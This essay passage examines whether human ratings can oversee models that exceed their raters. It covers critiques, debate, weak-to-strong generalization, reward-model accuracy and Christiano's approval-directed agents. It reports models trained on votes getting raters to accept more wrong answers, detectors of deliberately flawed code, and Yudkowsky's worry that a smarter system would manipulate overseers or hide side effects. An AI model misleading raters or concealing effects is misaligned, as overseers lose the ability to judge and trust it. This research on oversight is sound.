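Giving raters extra time also helps little unless the reward model can learn from the care they took. One of the two reward models for the reading questions was trained on judgments made without a time limit. But it was not given the passages, so it could not learn how the raters had told right answers from wrong ones.

Another approach is to look for signs of a bad output in the model's internal activity instead of its text. Wen and colleagues tried a detector of this kind that, in earlier work, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own model, which nobody had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, the detector did hardly better than guessing.

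Models can also help raters directly by pointing out possible faults. Stiennon and colleagues had already suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate quickly and accurately. William Saunders and others (2022) developed models that critique texts for human evaluators, and Nat McAleese and others (2024) applied the idea to bugs in code. The hope is that raters can confirm errors they would have missed on their own once they are shown where to look.

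In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Nakano and colleagues proposed debate to counter one-sided references, because each side has a reason to bring up evidence that the other leaves out. Alicia Parrish and others (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, but Julian Michael and others (2023) and Akbir Khan and others (2024) found that debate did help.

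Wen and colleagues note that most tests of such assistance do not use subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and others did. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters accepted 70.2% of wrong answers after the model was trained with general votes, up from 46.7% before. To undo that increase, critiques would have to expose about a third of the wrong answers that raters now accept, and closer to two-fifths in the other two settings.

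The critiques would also have to avoid leading raters to reject correct answers. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, half of them wrong, and accepts 35 of the 50 wrong ones. Critiques that expose a third of those 35 prevent about 12 mistakes. If mistaken critiques also lead the rater to reject 12 correct answers, the rater makes about as many mistakes as before.

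## Can ratings show that a model has exceeded its raters' ability to judge?

Ratings can show that a model judges as reliably as one hurried rater, and that it writes things its raters would not have thought of. Showing that the model is right where its raters would be wrong even after careful study requires a check independent of the ratings. Experiments with such a check have found that a model can surpass the judge that trained it, but the gains were smallest on the task closest to preference training.

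### Three ways to exceed a rater

Suppose people without legal training rate a model's comments on a rental contract. The model could exceed their judgment in three ways:

- It is more reliable than one rater's quick verdict. For example, it points out a clause that the rater skimmed past, and the rater would have agreed after a second reading.
- It produces something the raters would not have thought of but recognize as better, such as one plain sentence that replaces a tangled clause.
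- It is right where the raters would still choose wrongly after careful study. It comments that a housing law makes a clause void, and raters who have read the whole contract closely remain sure that the clause is binding.

Careful study is a matter of degree. Some of these raters would find the housing law if they had a week and a law library. Anyone who claims that a model has exceeded its raters' ability to judge therefore has to specify how much time and help the raters had.

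### Is a reward model more reliable than one rater?

A reward model also rates texts, so researchers can compare its reliability with a person's. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often a rater's choice between two summaries matched the choice of another rater, of their larger reward model, and of a group of raters.

| Source of the summaries | Another rater | Reward model | Group of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
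| Smaller imitation model, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Larger imitation model, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| Larger feedback model, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| Imitation model, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% |

The reward model matched a rater's choices about as often as a second rater did. The group matched them more often on all four sets, though some of these figures are imprecise. On the feedback model's summaries, the standard errors for the two human figures are about 6 and 8 points.

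Measuring agreement with the researchers' own choices gives the same ranking. On the smaller imitation model's summaries, a single rater agreed with the researchers 77.7% of the time, the reward model 78.0% and a group of raters 84.4%.

The first row also allows an estimate of how often each judge is right. Assume again that all raters are equally accurate and err independently. Agreement of 68.6% then means that each is right about 80.5% of the time. If the reward model is right with probability b, and its errors are independent of the raters' errors, then

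0.805b + 0.195(1 − b) = 0.708, which gives b ≈ 0.84.

The same calculation gives 90% for the group, which is what a majority of three such raters should achieve. The difference between 80% for a rater and 84% for the reward model is within the margin of error. The 84% may also be too high, because the reward model learned from these raters and may have picked up their shared biases.

Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, closing the 3.6-point gap in the first row to match a group would have taken about ten times as many comparisons or a model four times as large.

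Nakano and colleagues also plotted their reward models' accuracy against that of one person and of a group. For WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the model's size raised it by only about 0.4.

Ratings can support this kind of claim because researchers can check a quick verdict against a better one, such as a majority vote, a slower verdict or the outcome of a discussion. A model can also surpass individual people by averaging out their separate mistakes, as the chess models did.

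### Better than raters would have thought of

A win rate is the right measure for the claim that people recognize a model's text as better than what they would have written, because the claim is about their judgment. The evidence for this claim is fairly good. Raters narrowly preferred WebGPT's answers to those written by people from their own pool, and writers with graduate training slightly preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations to their peers' work.

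These results don't show that the raters could never have written the winning texts themselves. A demonstrator with another hour might have found the same sources as WebGPT. A stricter test would give people plenty of time to write their best answer, then show them the model's answer and ask whether they would swap. Some would presumably prefer their own answer out of pride, so other people with the same training should also judge the pairs.

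Recognizing quality also depends on the rater. The general readers in the fiction study liked chatbot prose that trained writers agreed was worse. Researchers can catch some of what ordinary raters miss by having experts recheck a sample of their choices, but this won't catch what the experts also miss.

### Why a win rate cannot show the rest

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that one text beats another in a preference experiment depends only on how much better it looks to the raters, after whatever study they have done. The texts' real quality can affect the result only by changing how good they look. If raters can't tell an expert's answer from one that merely sounds expert, the two answers look equally good and have the same win rate against any third answer.

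If raters prefer a model's answers to human ones in 70% of comparisons, that is evidence that the model's answers aren't visibly poor. But it doesn't help distinguish real expertise from a convincing imitation, because both would produce the same win rate.

When raters hold a firm but mistaken belief, they rate a correct model below one that shares their belief. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and careful raters are wrong about 10 of them. One model always answers correctly, and the other always gives the answer that the raters believe. The models tie on 90 questions, and raters prefer the mistaken answer on the other 10. If ties count as half a win, the correct model has a win rate of 45%.

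Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran an experiment that shows this effect in AI judges. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult requests. For example, a database command that deletes inactive users became one that deletes all users. Another model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback explaining the problem and once without.

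In 205 cases, the stronger of two models fixed the planted error when revising with the feedback but not without it. An ideal judge would always choose the corrected answer, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 54.6% of the time, with ties counted as failures. Anyone who saw only this win rate would conclude that the feedback had hardly helped.

The judge did better on the weaker model's revisions, choosing the corrected answer in 80.9% of 574 cases. This is likely because the stronger model could fix the easier errors without help, so only subtle ones remained in its set.

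On real conversations, the judge chose the revision that had fixed the problem only 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. These figures are less reliable because an AI also decided whether each problem had been fixed. Its decisions matched a human check well on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

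Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a model can judge corrections that it could not have made itself. Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback, so it could often recognize corrections that it could not make alone.

These are AI judges, and people may miss different errors. But the researchers could measure the judges' failures only because they knew where the errors were. Answer keys let Wen and colleagues measure human raters' failures in the same way. Without known errors or an answer key to check against, a 54.6% win rate looks like a near tie.

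### Can a model learn the truth from a judge who misses it?

A model may be right where its raters are wrong, even if their ratings can't reveal it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether a model can become more accurate than the supervisor it learns from. A small model stood in for the human raters, and a larger one stood in for a future system more accurate than people.

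The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new questions, mistakes included. They trained the large model on those labels and tested it against an answer key. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The measure of success was

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

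On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to encourage the student to keep its confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. When teacher and student differed most in size, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about a quarter to nearly 80%.

The results for reward modeling were much worse. Large reward models trained on small ones' choices between ChatGPT responses usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

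The reward-modeling test also could not check the human raters independently, because its answer key was made up of their choices. A student that was right where the raters were wrong would have lost points. The test therefore measured how well a model recovers human judgment from a poor imitation of it. The language tasks are better evidence that a student can avoid its teacher's errors.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives a mathematical account of when this works. Under idealized conditions, with error measured as average squared distance,

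student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the difference between their predictions. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and that difference is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This result assumes that the student can learn the correct rule, and that it fits the teacher's labels as closely as the rules it can learn allow.

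The theorem suggests which human mistakes a model is likely to learn. Scattered mistakes are hard to fit with a simple rule, so a model may not learn them. But a consistent preference for long or assertive answers is easy to learn, and a model that learns it perfectly is no better than its raters in that respect.

Burns and colleagues gave two other reasons why learning from people could be harder than learning from a small model, as the student did in their experiment. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. That writing also contains good human answers to tasks like the ones tested, so the student may have needed only a hint to use what it had already learned. A hint would not be enough if a task required knowledge that no person has.

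In 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents search for better training methods for this problem. On a pair of small open models, the agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for human researchers who tuned existing methods. But the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

### When does the raters' verdict set the standard?

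The argument so far assumes that raters' judgments can be right or wrong. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on which of three roles the raters play, and he thinks developers often mix these roles up.

The first is extension, in which raters try to choose as the developers would. The developers can overrule any choice they disagree with. Coyne puts the OpenAI studies of 2019, 2020 and 2022 in this group. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, defined their task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments".

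Raters can also supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes or prefers. This gives developers a reason to take raters seriously even when they disagree. Coyne gives the example of Bai and colleagues, who mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

In the last role, raters have authority. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act even if those decisions are wrong by some outside standard. A single crowdworker lacks this authority, but a group might have it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developers had agreed to be bound by its decisions.

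The possibility of surpassing the raters differs with the role:

| Raters' role | What makes a verdict right | Can a model be right when the raters are wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developers' judgment | Yes, if it agrees with the developers and the raters do not |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Yes, even if the developers are wrong too |
| Evidence about a community | What the community actually thinks | Yes, if the raters are a poor sample of the community |
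| Authority | The raters' decision, within reasonable limits | Only if the decision goes beyond those limits |

The reward model's 78.0% agreement with the researchers shows that a model can extend their judgment by standing in for them about as well as a rater can, but it doesn't test whether the researchers' judgments are correct.

Taste is the clearest case where raters' verdicts help set the standard. If the intended audience of a bedtime story has heard two versions and prefers the first, it makes little sense to insist that the second is better for them. A model can still predict their taste better than a friend could, or write a story none of them would have imagined. Different groups can also want different things, as the general readers and trained writers did, and someone then has to decide whose preferences count.

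Factual accuracy, by contrast, does not depend at all on what raters think. A model can be right about a medical claim when every rater is wrong. For factual questions, Coyne recommends choosing raters by their expertise and checking whether they agree with one another, though they may agree because they share a misconception.

Usefulness depends on both preference and fact, because people decide what they want from an answer, but not whether the answer provides it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to separate the two in the real conversations they studied. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan is stating a preference, and the original recipe may have been good. Their filter kept only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9% of cases.

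Coyne therefore recommends asking about each quality separately and choosing raters and a method to suit it. An overall win rate combines taste, usefulness and accuracy in one number. Nakano and colleagues collected some separate judgments, such as how well sources supported each claim. They trained the reward model to predict some of these as well, but this did not make it significantly better at predicting the overall verdict. That is a limited test of Coyne's proposal, because they did not measure accuracy in any other way.

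Coyne also suggests that raters may disagree so often partly because their instructions are vague. Someone told to check that an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. Some of the disagreement that the earlier calculations treat as random error could therefore come from raters answering different questions.

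### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed building AI systems around human approval in 2014, six years before the summarization study he helped lead. His essay, reproduced on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

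Christiano saw this as a safer alternative to giving an AI a goal. If Hugh rates actions lazily, Arthur's work should merely be mediocre. An AI with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it against Hugh's wishes and hide what it was doing.

He accepted that the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, for example, Arthur should play moves that are actually good, but this procedure has him play moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano gave five reasons why the arrangement could still be worth having:

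- Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once without doing the work.
- Hugh can, hypothetically, think about each decision for far longer than would be practical if he had to make it himself.
- He can rate small steps as well as final choices. A chess program's overseer could rate how it explores possible moves, and billions of well-judged small steps could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.
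- He can have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.
- Arthur can help Hugh become a better overseer, or act as the overseer of a more capable successor.

Most of these reasons involve strengthening the overseer. The resulting system could far exceed what Hugh would ordinarily do or approve of, but if it works as described, its final choices still have to satisfy the strengthened overseer. Christiano's argument therefore requires a model that is more reliable than a quick verdict, and an overseer who can recognize good actions he would not have thought of. The model doesn't have to be right where the strengthened overseer would still be wrong, but the overseer must be strengthened enough that he would miss few important mistakes.

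Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, doubts that it can go that far. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he criticizes Christiano's later plan to strengthen an overseer by combining the work of many limited agents. He imagines agents that each live for one day, start knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how a large number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus.

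They might follow a procedure that produces the method without any of them understanding it. Their good intentions would not then protect the result, because none of them could tell whether the method was being used for good or bad.

In Yudkowsky's other example, an overseer can easily verify that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but would find it much harder to verify that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Approving the visible result doesn't rule out a side effect that people can't detect. If a much smarter system were trained to win the approval of ordinary people, he would expect it to find ways of manipulating them.

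Christiano replies in the same document that these are real difficulties. He agrees that his method can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expects people to "eventually converge to good enough answers", even if each person has only a short time to think. To catch hidden side effects, he would use an overseer smarter than the system it checks and give it some access to that system's internal reasoning. He thinks he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether difficult thinking can be broken into small parts, and he proposes testing this on simple tasks.

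The idea that people will converge on good answers is still a conjecture, though the proposal to test it is sensible. Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example is also hard to answer with more thinking time alone, because an overseer has to know what to look for.

Steven Byrnes raises a similar problem in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). An AI inventing new nanotechnology would consider plans in terms that its human supervisor has never heard of, so predicting the supervisor's opinion would not guide it. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for strengthening an overseer would work very well. He still thinks the basic idea may be worth saving, and compares it to staying honest because someone you admire would disapprove of a lie. He has no solution to the supervisor's limited knowledge.

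The preference experiments support part of what Christiano's argument needs. Reward models can match one rater's verdict, and people can recognize some texts as better than those they or their peers would write. But these models learned from verdicts people actually gave, often within minutes, whereas Arthur has to predict what Hugh would conclude after long thought. Researchers could test whether a model can make this kind of prediction by training it on many quick verdicts, then checking whether it predicts the same people's slow, well-informed verdicts better than their own quick verdicts do.

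In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano writes that evaluating the consequences of an AI's actions is hard, and that some outputs look fine but are actually bad. He does not claim that the experiments solved this problem. He defends the early work partly because researchers can use it to study such failures, for example by training a model with a weak overseer and having a stronger one check the results. One of his research priorities is getting correct answers from AI systems when overseers can't easily judge those answers and no other feedback is available.
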